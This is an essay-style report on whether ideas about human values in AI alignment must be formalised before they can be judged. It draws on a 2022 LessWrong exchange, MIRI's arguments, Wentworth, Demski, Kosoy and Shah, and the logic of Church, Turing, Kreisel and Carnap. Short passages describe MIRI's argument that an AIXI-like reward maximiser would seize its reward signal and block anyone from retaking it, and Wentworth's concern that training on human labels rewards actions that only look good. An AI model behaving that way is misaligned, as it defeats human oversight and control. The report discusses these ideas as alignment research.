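# Whether an idea about values must be put into mathematics before it can be judged fairly

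## What is being asked for when an idea must be put into mathematics

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of its work consists of proposals about values, which are accounts of what human values are or ways to make a system act on them. Some proposals are plain essays, and others are written as definitions and theorems. To formalise a proposal is to restate it in defined mathematical or logical terms, so that what follows from it no longer depends on how a reader interprets the words. People in the field disagree about whether an author must formalise a proposal before anyone else owes it a response. This report calls the rule that the author must do so first the formality requirement.

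The shortest statement of the rule appeared in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. On 27 August a pseudonymous member, Q Home, posted a long essay, *Informal semantics and Orders*. It starts from the idea that every concept has many versions. "Beast" can mean any animal, a cruel person, a very skilled one, a task of another order of difficulty, or the untamed side of someone's character. Q Home ordered these senses by how specific and deep a quality each one picks out, then by how much each one contrasts its object with other things. Each order simplifies the word. Q Home claimed that thinking consists of merging many such arbitrary orders into less arbitrary ones, by some rule about as simple as Bayes's rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence). In Q Home's view, whoever found that rule would understand human concepts in general, including human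 values.

Q Home acknowledged not having the rule and asked for help finding it. The essay suggests starting with objects that are easy to model, such as the shapes of video-game levels cut up into cubes. So Q Home already planned to use mathematics, but wanted discussion to come first.

The essay received ten comments, five of them by Q Home. One reader suspected that its mathematical vocabulary felt right to Q Home but wasn't useful, and invited Q Home to prove him wrong with a very short post containing "math that I would find useful" and an example. This reader was very probably Charlie Steiner, who has a doctorate in physics and writes about how AI systems might learn values. Q Home's reply mentions the reader's own post *Models Modeling Models*, which is part of Steiner's series *Reducing Goodhart*. A second, unidentified reader congratulated Q Home on writing the trippiest thing on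 the site in a while, and recommended using common mathematical terms, such as sets and sequences, and a small example with numbers to get more concrete feedback.

Q Home told Steiner that there was no model yet and that the idea was supposed to narrow down which model to look for, then asked whether anything besides useful mathematics could change his opinion. Steiner did not answer. In reply to the second reader, Q Home admitted to being bad at mathematics, offered to work on a formal version with someone's help, and attempted the small example on the spot. Q Home then used the phrase "No math, no feedback" and warned that if the requirement was irrational, it would put people at risk. Q Home was asking whether the rule made sense, and neither reader had stated it in those words.

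In the small example, Q Home tried to follow the second reader's advice. Suppose some data rank three sets in the order A, C, B, where A contains 9 and 1, B contains 5 and −3, and C contains 4 and 4. Ranking the sets by their sums reproduces this order, but ranking them by their largest element gives A, B, C. Q Home then merged the two rules by scoring each set by its sum or its largest element, whichever is larger. The scores become 10 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C, which again gives the order A, C, B.

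Q Home called this example probably oversimplified. It is, but it still gives a critic more to work with than several pages of the essay. A reader can check that adding the scores already gives the right order, so merging them gained nothing here. Taking the smaller of the two scores gives 9, 2 and 4 for A, B and C, and averaging them gives 9.5, 3.5 and 6. Both also produce the order A, C, B. The example therefore doesn't determine the rule for merging, which Q Home most wanted to find. But a reader can now see that a case in which the candidate rules disagree would help.

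### Three claims behind one phrase

A person might reject an informal idea, one in ordinary language whose key terms have no mathematical definition, for any of several reasons.

One view is that nobody can judge an idea about values until it is put into mathematics, because an idea whose terms are undefined is too vague to be right or wrong. Since this is a claim that such judgment is impossible, a single informal idea that readers accepted or rejected for good reasons would refute it.

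Another claim is that readers can judge an informal idea but don't owe it to the author to do so. Their time is limited, and they are free to use it on texts that are easier to check. Because this claim is about obligation, a list of informal ideas that turned out well could not refute it on its own, though it might make readers wonder what they have been missing.

Finally, someone might hold that people can judge, debate and improve an informal idea, but should formalize it before relying on it, for instance by building a powerful system around it. How convincing this view is depends on how often informal ideas fail in ways that a formal version would have revealed, and on how much damage a failure would do.

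Q Home argued mainly against the view that nobody can judge. The reply to the second reader said it would be "simply irrational" to have no opinion on whether something simpler than shard theory might explain human thinking, and that merely hearing a possibility one had not considered should move one's estimates a little. (Shard theory holds that values form through negotiation among many parts of the mind.) That seems right, but having an opinion doesn't oblige a reader to write it up for the author, and a slightly raised estimate is no reason to build anything.

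Neither reader said that an informal idea can't be judged. Steiner judged this one on the spot, in prose and unfavourably, but he would go on doubting it until he saw mathematics that worked. That comes closest to the claim about reliance, in a mild and personal form. The second reader predicted that more precise terms would bring more concrete feedback from the forum, which assumes that vaguer terms bring some. Neither of them mentioned what readers owe. The essay did get feedback without mathematics. One commenter summarised it in a few sentences that Q Home accepted as fair, and another asked how it would handle languages that put adjectives in a different order.

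"No math, no feedback" is harsher than anything anyone wrote in the thread, but it is easy to see why it felt accurate to Q Home, whose later profile page says they do philosophical research without mathematical or programming skills. Two readers had asked for mathematics, and nobody had answered the question of whether anything else would do.

### How formal is formal enough

"Put it into mathematics" can mean a rough calculation with a dozen numbers or a proof that a computer has verified. The difference is easiest to see by making one idea about values steadily more formal. A familiar example is the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more.

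Readers can already criticize this idea when it is stated in prose. In a 2025 discussion, Q Home objected without any mathematics to a similar definition, which takes values to be the decisions people would converge on with ever more knowledge. The objection was that some knowledge changes what a person values. A man who learned every unkind thought his wife had ever had about him might stop loving her, but it is far from obvious that an AI should therefore treat him as someone who wants a divorce.

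A **numbered argument** makes it easier to find the weak step:

1. People often want something only because they believe something false.
2. If the truth would remove the want, satisfying the want does not serve the person.
3. An AI should serve people.
4. So an AI should act on the wants that people would have if they knew the truth.

Someone can accept the first three lines and still reject the fourth. Those three lines give a reason to ignore wants that knowledge would remove, but not to act on wants that knowledge would create, such as the one in the husband's case.

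A **toy example** is a deliberately small case that someone works through to see what an idea implies. For example, three villagers might score two options, keeping the old well or digging a new one, from 0 to 10. They score both options first with no special information, again after learning that the old well contains arsenic, and a third time after also learning that a cheap filter removes most of the arsenic.

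| What they know | Keep: Ana, Ben, Cara | Total | Dig: Ana, Ben, Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 8, 7, 3 | 18 | 4, 5, 6 | 15 |
| Arsenic | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 7, 6, 8 | 21 |
| Arsenic and filter | 6, 6, 1 | 13 | 5, 5, 7 | 17 |

The majority favours keeping the well, then digging, then keeping the well again, so what the village would choose "if they knew more" depends on how much more. In the last row, two out of three villagers would rather keep the well, but the totals favour digging because Cara feels strongly. The original sentence gave no hint whether to follow the majority or the totals.

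With **definitions**, an author has to settle it. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the AI, *T* the set of all relevant truths, and uᵢ(a, T) the score that person *i* would give action *a* after learning everything in *T*. Let wᵢ be the weight that person *i*'s score carries. The AI should then choose the action *a* in *A* that makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁u₁(a, T) + w₂u₂(a, T) + … + wₙuₙ(a, T)

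Now the AI adds scores instead of counting heads, and it uses all of the relevant truths. The sum is meaningful only if a 7 from Ana means the same as a 7 from Cara, and somebody has to pick the weights. The idea's central phrase, what a person would want after learning more, has been replaced by the letter *u*, which is no clearer. People may end up with different scores if they hear the same facts in a different order, or from a friend instead of an opponent, but uᵢ(a, T) doesn't include the order or the teacher.

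**Pseudocode**, an outline of a program in half-ordinary language, turns the definition into steps:

```
for each action a in A:
    total[a] = 0
    for each person i:
        j = person i after learning everything in T
        total[a] = total[a] + w[i] * score(j, a)
choose the action with the largest total
```

Most of these lines are routine, but nobody knows how to write the fourth. It would have to compute what would become of a particular person who learned more than any human could hold in mind, and it is unclear whether the result would still be that person in any sense that matters.

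A **theorem** is still possible. Suppose every weight is positive. If every informed person scores action *a* at least as high as action *b*, and at least one scores it higher, then the AI will never choose *b* while *a* is available. To prove this, subtract the total for *b* from the total for *a*. Each person contributes their weight times the difference between their two scores. No contribution is negative and at least one is positive, so *a* has the larger total. Anyone who accepts the definitions has to accept the theorem. But the proof would work just as well if *u* stood for each person's height in centimetres, so it doesn't show whether *u* captures what people would want.

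The most formal option is a **machine-checked proof**, which an author writes so that a computer can verify every step from the stated axioms. For a theorem this simple the job is small, but the author must state assumptions that were left unstated in the proof on paper, such as that the number of people is finite. This assumption matters for a proposal for the whole of humanity, because if "people" includes everyone who will ever live, and there is no last generation, both totals could be infinite and the subtraction would make no sense.

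So this idea can be put fully into mathematics while its least clear phrase remains unclear. A reader who knows only that a proposal contains a theorem still has to ask what the theorem's symbols stand for.

Mathematicians do not usually write at the machine-checked end, either. Avigad argues in *The design of mathematical language* (2023) that formal languages fail to account for features of ordinary mathematical language that people need to communicate and draw inferences. He adds that many of these features do not depend on the choice of formal system, so tying them to a particular one brings in unnecessary detail. Someone who asks for "math" in a forum comment most likely wants what mathematicians mostly write, which is careful prose with definitions in it. The two readers in 2022 wanted roughly that. Nobody asked Q Home for a theorem; the second reader asked for standard terms and a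 toy example, and Steiner asked for a short explanation and an example.

### A formal proposal is not a formal goal

The demand is also ambiguous in another way, which causes more confusion than the matter of degree. An author can state a proposal in mathematics so that people can assess it, and an engineer can give an AI system a mathematical goal to pursue. Either can happen without the other. "Let the AI maximise the country's measured economic output" is an informal proposal for a mathematical goal. Conversely, a researcher might precisely define a system that asks people for permission before every major step, and prove theorems about when it asks, without anyone having written down what those people value.

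Mistakes in a formula also matter more when a working system pursues it than when it is only a proposal. If the villagers' formula is a proposal, a critic who notices that it ignores the order in which people learn things can write a comment, and the author can repair it. If the formula is a system's goal, the system acts on it as it stands. Such a system could not observe the informed scores, so it would have to estimate them and pick the action with the highest estimated total. This would favor actions whose totals it had overestimated. The problem is a form of Goodhart's law, which gives Steiner's series its title and holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once somebody aims at it. One can therefore ask an author for mathematics and still worry a good deal about machines that pursue formulas.

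Q Home's essay contains its own objection to formal goals. In its example, you live alone on an empty planet until one other person arrives and becomes your friend. She then gets lost in a dangerous forest, and you must decide whether to risk your life to save her. Q Home doubted that a ready-made utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, could settle this, because it is unclear whether the number should measure her life, your own, your life with her, or your life adjusted for her wish that you stay safe. That may be a good reason not to hand an AI such a function, but it does not answer Steiner or the second reader, who had asked for a clearer account of how the ordering and merging was supposed to work. Q Home's three small sets of numbers were a first attempt at such an account, and they assigned no utility to anything.

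## Arguments that an idea cannot be tested until it is formal

Much of the case for demanding mathematics comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, and from people close to it. They have argued that authors discover what is missing from an idea when they write it formally, and that a formal statement stops them from changing the idea under criticism. Both are reasons to doubt that readers can judge an informal idea. They have also argued that loosely defined goals fail when a capable system pursues them, and that only formal systems come with guarantees, but these are mostly reasons not to rely on an informal idea.

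### Writing an idea down exposes what is missing

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that supposedly played chess by clockwork. He was right that a person must be hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from another, and the opponent can do anything the rules allow. Poe argued for this conclusion in prose, though he thought it "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

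In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess if a computer were powerful enough to run it. The computer lists every legal move, every legal reply to each, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The list is enormous but finite, because a game counts as a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The computer then works backwards from the endings.

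A smaller game shows how this answers Poe. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one or two matches left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move has to leave one or two, and so loses. With four left, the player to move should therefore take one, leaving three. The opponent can then take one or two, but loses either way. A machine only needs a reply to each move its opponent could make, whereas Poe assumed it would have to know which move the opponent was going to make.

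MIRI's researchers use the term "unbounded analysis" for describing a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. They do this to show that they understand the problem, not to produce a useful program. Claude Shannon described such a program for chess in 1950, 47 years before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also depended on new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move. The researchers argue that someone who couldn't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less, and is probably confused about what a solution would involve. By this test everyone is confused about values, because nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI, even on a computer larger than the universe.

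Notation alone doesn't remove the confusion. A philosopher of chess might say that an ideal program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and write G(m) for the goodness of move m. A programmer then writes the code that draws the board and accepts the opponent's moves, using random numbers for G as a placeholder. After finishing everything else, the programmer notices that nobody has said how to compute G, just as nobody had said how to compute *u* in the villagers' formula. The programmer could have found the gap much sooner by trying to write pseudocode for G on a whiteboard.

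MIRI's researchers also warn that a formal treatment can leave out the hard part of a problem. Their "tiling agents" problem is how an AI could decide to build a successor that keeps its goals. An easy answer is to have the first AI simulate the second exactly and look at what it does. But a simulator has to be larger than what it simulates, so every successor would have to be weaker than its maker, which defeats the purpose. The researchers therefore required the first AI to approve its successor by reasoning about it in general terms, without knowing its exact actions. They couldn't meet this requirement even for an idealised AI with unlimited time to search for proofs, and concluded that they had reached something they didn't understand. They worked on the problem for about nine years using only paper and whiteboards.

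A formula can also leave the hard part of a problem unsolved inside one of its terms. There are good formal descriptions of an AI that stands outside its world and exchanges only signals with it. A real AI is part of the world and could damage its own hardware, for example by dropping an anvil on it. An author might add to the old formula a term for "the value of all effects on the AI's own hardware". If nobody can say how to compute that term, the author has only given the problem a symbol. In MIRI's experience, a paper that was very easy to write is a warning sign of both mistakes.

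These are good reasons for authors to try to write their ideas as instructions, but weaker reasons for readers to wait for that before judging them. A reader in 1836 could have refuted Poe with four matches and a paragraph of prose. If that reader had insisted on a formal version first, Poe would have struggled to supply one, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did not work out the mathematical theory of computation until the 1930s. MIRI itself says that Shannon succeeded where Poe failed because he had this theory to build on. An author today may likewise have a question about values for which nobody has yet invented the right mathematics.

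### A formal statement is harder to retreat from

Suppose someone proposes to reward an AI for making people happy. A critic objects that the AI would drug them, and the proposer replies that this isn't real happiness. The critic then objects that the AI would tell them comforting lies, and the proposer replies that of course the happiness has to be informed. Each reply may be an honest clarification, or the proposer may never have had a definite idea and may be building one from the objections. The critic can't tell which, and has still not refuted the proposal.

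The standard example of a proposal that doesn't allow this is AIXI, a complete mathematical description of an ideal AI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, then acts. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that do not fit what has happened so far. It weights the remaining programs by length, halving the weight for each extra bit, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

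Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing a button would earn 1 point if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.8. Pulling a lever would earn 3 points if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.6, so AIXI presses the button. The full version does this for infinitely many programs and for long sequences of future actions, so no real computer could run it.

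MIRI's researchers argue that such a machine, if it could exist, would wipe out humanity. Under the formula, the machine acts to collect reward, and the surest way to do that is to seize whatever sends the reward signal and keep anyone from ever taking it back. Appealing to what Hutter meant would not answer this argument, because the formula determines what the machine does and his intentions are not part of it. The researchers regard this as a turning point for the field, because for the first time a critic could point to a complete design and show why it would not share human values.

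An idea stated in ordinary language can sometimes be tested too. "Let the AI maximise the country's measured economic output" contains no symbols, but a critic can object that cleaning up an oil spill adds to measured output, and the author cannot reply that measured output excludes the cleanup. Formality doesn't rule out every retreat, either. AIXI stands outside its world, so a defender could still say that a real machine, made of parts that it could damage, would behave differently. The author of a formula can also amend it, but the change is visible, so everyone knows which version a criticism refuted. An author who numbers the claims in an essay and marks later changes gets much of the same advantage.

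A retreat can also improve a proposal. The author who moves from happiness to informed happiness has a better proposal because a critic was willing to argue with the vague version. MIRI's researchers concede that not every key issue about AI and values can be put into formal terms. They recommend formality partly because it helps people build on each other's criticism, which depends on people criticising.

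### Loose definitions break under pressure

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from Goodhart's law and retells the story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded it for total weight, it made nails that were more like lumps of steel.

Some invented numbers show why the planners might not have seen this coming. Say that the factory gets 100 kilograms of steel a month.

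| Weight of one nail | Nails made | Share strong enough to use | Useful nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 5 g | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| 2 g | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 0.5 g | 200,000 | 0% | 0 |

As long as nails weigh between 5 and 10 grams, counting them is an excellent way to measure how useful the factory is, and years of records from ordinary factories would confirm it. A manager under pressure to raise the count then moves to the bottom row, where there are no records.

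Wentworth expects the same from an AI that people train by labelling its actions good or bad. If people sometimes label a bad action good because it looks good, training favours actions that look good, whether or not they are. Even if the labels are perfect, the AI may learn a goal that matches them in training but not in other situations. In both cases the results look fine at first.

Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every definition is an imperfect stand-in and that Goodhart's law always applies. His counterexample comes from electronics. An engineer wants the radio noise from a device to reveal nothing about the signals inside it. Requiring zero correlation between the two isn't enough, because an eavesdropper may still be able to learn something about the signals. Suppose the secret signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise is its square. The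 correlation is zero, because high noise occurs as often with −1 as with 1. But whenever the noise is 0, the eavesdropper knows that the signal is 0. The noise reveals 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits of information.

If the engineer instead requires zero mutual information between the noise and the secret, hearing the noise doesn't change the probability of any possible value of the secret. No method of analysis, however clever, can then extract the secret from the noise. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this kind of pressure a "true name". He would like one for human values, or for a substitute such as doing what a person means.

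A true name doesn't have to be exact. Wentworth explained in the comments that an approximation is safe to maximise if it is close everywhere. Suppose a score never differs from an option's true value by more than 3 points, and the best option is truly worth 90. That option scores at least 87, so the highest-scoring option does too, and its true value is at least 84. The nail count fails because it is close only in some places. It overstates the number of useful nails by at most 1,000 in the first two rows of the table, but by 200,000 in the last.

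The commenter TLW objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device. If two fair coins each came up heads, heads, tails, a calculation from those flips would suggest that either coin's result fully determines the other's. Wentworth replied that programmers routinely avoid infinite loops although no general method can detect them all, and that engineers can likewise design for almost no leakage. TLW answered that a programmer can read the program, whereas an engineer has only measurements of the physical world.

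Another commenter drew a more useful distinction between two ways a device can leak. An eavesdropper may exploit a known channel in an unexpected way, or the engineer may have overlooked a channel, such as the vibration of the casing. The definition protects against clever use of the radio noise, but not against a vibration that nobody thought to measure. Once someone has noticed the vibration, the engineer can use the definition to work out what to check.

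When the subject is values, the search for true names soon leads to questions far from the original one. When a reader asked why, Wentworth wrote a short dialogue in which a philosopher begins a question about Alice and Bob, who both want an apple, but never gets to finish it because an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what wanting is. The philosopher suggests a utility function. The researcher asks what goes into it, learns that it takes variables from Alice's and Bob's models of the world, and asks what makes any of those variables correspond to a real apple. A reader pointed out that the philosopher's question probably didn't depend on apples, and that a few lines of code in which an apple is an object with an owner would have been enough. This seems right if the philosopher wanted to ask about fairness, but the code would not be enough for a machine that has to hand over a real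 apple.

Wentworth also admits that people used competition and reputation to solve the problem of making good nails long before anyone had robust mathematics for either, and that one kind of cipher was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He answers that people also got markets and ciphers wrong many times, often disastrously, and that with a powerful AI they might not notice a mistake until too late. He adds that a true name has to pass tests in the world as well as in mathematics. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex_Altair describes this sort of research as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, since mathematicians may choose axioms that reflect nothing in reality.

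Abram Demski, who spent years at MIRI, says in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that the idea of true names "sounds like magic" and is too restrictive, though he does not think Wentworth is exactly wrong. He prefers the example of the quantilizer, a system that limits how hard it optimises. It starts with a set of plans that people might plausibly follow, ranks them by how well they seem to serve the goal, and picks one at random from the best fraction instead of taking the top-ranked one.

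Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them looks wonderful but would be a catastrophe. A person who picks at random will choose that plan once in 1,000 times on average. A system that always takes the top-ranked plan will choose the catastrophe every time if it ranks first. A quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth, or 100 plans, so its risk is at most 1 in 100. In general, picking at random from the best fraction *q* multiplies the risk of catastrophe by at most 1/*q*, because no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before.

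The guarantee gets weaker as *q* shrinks. With the top hundredth of plans the risk may be 1 in 10, and with only the single best plan catastrophe may be certain. A quantilizer therefore fails under too much optimisation, which a true name is not supposed to do, but the theory specifies exactly how much is too much. The proof also does not require a definition of catastrophe. It works for any bad outcome that rarely results from the plans people would follow, though the proof cannot establish which outcomes those are. A proposal can thus be formal about how a system chooses and still leave its central value term, "catastrophe", in ordinary language.

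Demski still thinks that stating a problem clearly is often half the work. But while researchers remain confused about the key concepts, he would rather state many of the field's problems informally, to allow more than one formal version.

### Only formal systems come with guarantees

Demski summarised another argument in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), a post about an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. He wrote that MIRI's research on the foundations of agency starts, in some sense, from the fact that human values are currently an informal object. Because people can get meaningful guarantees only for formal systems, he reasoned, researchers need to formalise concepts like human values before they can have formal guarantees of safety.

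A commenter doubted that this had ever been MIRI's main concern and quoted a different account. According to that account, nearly all the effort should go into getting an AI to do something modest that requires great intelligence, such as building two strawberries that are identical down to the cell, without causing anything strange or harmful. On this view, if a design for this needed a full theory of ethics, its developers would have made a catastrophic mistake and should start again. Demski called the quotation a good citation and said that his own description was "a caricature and not what anyone said at any point". He added that MIRI warned against the mistake because they thought it was easy to make.

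The argument also fails to show that a guarantee must refer to human values. If guarantees require formal systems, it follows only that whatever they refer to must be formal. The guarantee for quantilizers is stated in terms of probabilities and plans. A guarantee for the strawberry machine might concern how much of the world it disturbs. That is hard to define, but defining it is not the same as giving a theory of what people value.

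Experience had meanwhile changed Demski's mind about how much informal methods could achieve. In the comments, he wrote that he would have expected it to be difficult to build a system that understood and cared about human requests as well as GPT-4 did. He added that language models had moved him towards Paul Christiano's side in some of Christiano's debates with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano's approach relies more on proposing concrete schemes and repairing them. Demski concluded that safety was easier than he had expected at that level of ability, though not that it was easy or solved. He also thought models like o1 were moving in the wrong direction.

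The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had already argued at length in a comment thread about whether theorems are necessary. Kosoy argued that people can learn about future systems from experiments on today's only if they have a theory of what carries over. In Kosoy's view, trial and error is enough for tasks that are familiar or where failure does little harm, but the losses would be too great with a spaceship to Mars or a superintelligent AI. Shah did not object to theory in general, but doubted theoretical guarantees of safety because they rest on assumptions that tend to fail in a complicated world.

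He gave the example of an engineer who assumes that the force on a bridge will never exceed some value K and proves that the bridge will stand. The bridge collapses anyway because of resonance, which the engineer hadn't thought of. Kosoy replied that a proper proof would have covered resonance anyway, because resonance follows from the equations of motion.

A simple model of a bridge that swings on a spring supports both Kosoy and Shah. A steady push of size K moves the bridge by K divided by the stiffness of the spring. If the bridge loses little energy as it swings, for example with a damping ratio of 0.01, the same push repeated in time with its natural swing moves it 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 times as far. An engineer who writes down the equation of motion will find this without having heard of resonance, as Kosoy said. But if the engineer considers only steady pushes, the bridge can still collapse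 despite a flawless proof that it is safe, which was Shah's worry. Shah added that bridges had fallen, so any earlier proof of their safety must have rested on a false assumption.

Shah's other example was programming. He handled unfamiliar problems well without proving his code correct or having a mathematical theory of how to write it. Kosoy answered that she often chose an algorithm, such as one for solving a system of equations, because there was a proof that it worked. She said that even in easy cases she could turn her reasoning into a proof if she wanted to, and that mathematicians work in much the same way. She joked that she had made a sandwich that morning without building a mathematical theory. Shah replied that the ingredients must have been arranged a little differently from ever before, and asked why, if she could extrapolate to a new sandwich without theorems, she shouldn't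 trust the same kind of reasoning about AI.

Kosoy's remarks about stakes partly answer this, since a bad sandwich does little harm. But high stakes do not always favour the more rigorous plan, as Shah showed with an example. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to report whether there were more heads or tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreading each flip. A perfect machine is so hard to build that you have only an even chance of finishing it in time. The first machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because a misreading rarely changes the majority. Betting on the perfect machine gives the right answer 75% of the time, if you guess whenever it isn't ready. Shah didn't offer this as a realistic model of AI, but it shows that the choice depends on how likely the theory is to be ready in time and how much harm the cruder method's errors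 would do.

Kosoy agreed that under time pressure it might be better to combine unrealistic models, experiments and informal reasoning, but saw no reason to give up on realistic theory so soon. Shah remarked that people in AI safety had argued a great deal, without any mathematical theory, about whether humanity was doomed if it had no proof of safety. Kosoy accepted that such arguments were valid evidence and that some were important, but she didn't think they could settle the big questions.

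## Arguments that a formal statement must itself be judged informally

The theorem about the villagers would hold even if *u* measured their height, so it can't show whether a definition of *u* is adequate, meaning how well it captures the informal idea behind it. The argument in this section is that no proof can establish adequacy, because a proof only connects formal statements with each other, while judging adequacy requires comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. If that is right, readers who insist on seeing the mathematics first will still have to judge an informal idea afterwards.

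### The case of computation

Logicians faced this problem in the 1930s with a concept that looks much easier to define than human values. They wanted an exact definition of an "effective method", which is a way of getting an answer by rote, as in long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions: the method consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps, a person can carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it takes no insight or ingenuity. These conditions are not fully exact, because the last one leaves "insight" undefined.

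In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed an exact definition of what a person could calculate by rote, based on repeated substitution of symbols. Alan Turing independently proposed another, based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The two definitions look very different, but it is a theorem that they pick out the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis, the further claim that these functions include everything a person could calculate by rote, is not a theorem. Church had presented his version as a definition, but the logician Emil Post objected that this disguised a hypothesis and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

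In 1935 Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, considered Church's proposed definition of computability thoroughly unsatisfactory, but he later called Turing's correct beyond any doubt. Both definitions cover the same functions, so he can't have preferred Turing's for covering more. But Turing had also argued in prose that a simple machine could imitate each step of a clerk's calculation, because a clerk can take in only a few symbols at a glance and has only finitely many states of mind. Church agreed that Turing's version made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident.

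Informal reasoning about a definition can also be conclusive. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, argues that it is possible to prove things about an informal concept. His example concerns the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. They include addition, multiplication, powers and almost everything else in everyday arithmetic, so someone might propose that they are all the functions anyone can compute by rote.

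A clerk could list the recipes for all primitive recursive functions of one number, *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. The function *g*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1 differs from each *fₙ* at the number *n*, so it is not primitive recursive. If *f*₃(3) is 10, for example, then *g*(3) is 11. But the clerk can compute *g*(*n*) by looking up recipe *n*, applying it to *n* and adding 1, so a definition of computability that includes only primitive recursive functions is too narrow. The proof requires only that a reader can see that following the clerk's instructions takes no ingenuity. The same argument doesn't work against Turing's definition, because some of his machines never finish, and Turing proved that no machine of his kind can identify them all.

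So a reader with only an informal grasp of a concept can sometimes refute a formal definition for good. Confirming one is harder.

### How informal reasoning can fix an exact concept

The logician Georg Kreisel thought that confirmation was sometimes possible too. In 1967 he defended what he called informal rigour, which Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct as a two-stage method. A person first reflects on an ordinary concept, drops its doubtful properties and writes down the evident ones as principles. They then combine these principles with mathematical theorems to answer an open question or define the concept exactly.

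Kreisel admitted that a first look at a traditional notion almost always turns up unexpected ambiguities. He thought the shock leads people to expect endless ambiguities and conclude that the notion has no real content. But he claimed that in many cases a few basic distinctions were enough to get decisive results.

Kreisel's best-known example is logical validity. Roughly, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its non-logical words mean. He considered arguments built from words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some", where "all" and "some" refer to things, not their properties. Smith presents the case by placing validity between two exact conditions.

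An argument meets the narrow condition if someone can derive its conclusion from its premises with the rules in a standard logic textbook. Each rule preserves truth, so every such argument is valid.

An argument meets the wide condition if no reinterpretation of it as an argument about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The argument "Everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires" fails this condition. If the people are numbers and "admires" means "is smaller than", the premise is true because every number is smaller than some number, but the conclusion is false because no number is larger than all of them. Any such reinterpretation shows that an argument is invalid, so every valid argument meets the wide condition.

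The valid arguments thus lie between the two conditions. Such bounds can still leave cases undecided, as when we know only that every man over seven feet is tall and no man under five feet is. Here, however, a theorem closes the gap. The usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every argument that meets the wide condition also meets the narrow one. The two conditions therefore cover exactly the same arguments, and these must be the valid ones.

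In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2016) objects that only part of such an argument is mathematical. The theorem relates the exact conditions to each other, but someone still has to accept that the informal concept lies between them. This is true, but it doesn't make the argument weak, because a reader has to accept only two modest claims, and the theorem then settles many cases the reader has never considered.

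The more serious limitation is that the concept must already be fairly precise. Smith points out that people's first ideas about validity are muddled. He thinks untrained intuition doesn't settle whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. Nor does it settle whether every statement follows from a contradiction, as the textbook rules imply, or whether premises must be relevant to the conclusion. Before Kreisel's argument can begin, logicians have to refine these ideas into a more precise but still informal notion, and they could reasonably have refined them differently.

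A squeezing argument about values would need a similar pair of conditions. For what the villagers would choose between keeping the old well and digging a new one, the narrow condition could be that everyone scores an option higher than the alternative, and the wide condition that at least one person does. When the villagers know only about the arsenic, all three prefer to dig, so the conditions agree. Once they also know about the filter, Ana and Ben prefer to keep the well and Cara prefers to dig, so both options meet the wide condition and neither meets the narrow one. No theorem can prove that the conditions always agree, because here they don't. Someone might find tighter conditions, but they would have to choose between counting how many people prefer each option and adding up their scores, and people who fully understand the question disagree about that.

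### Replacing a concept instead of capturing it

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted philosophy to be as exact as physics, did not think that a formal concept had to match the informal one perfectly. In 1950 he described a procedure that he called explication, in which someone replaces an inexact concept with an exact one. He gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
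- **Exactness:** explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, to prove many theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

One of Carnap's examples is the word "fish". People once used it for almost anything that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out, because they could say much more about the animals that remained. The new concept differs a lot from the old one, but Carnap didn't consider this a mistake.

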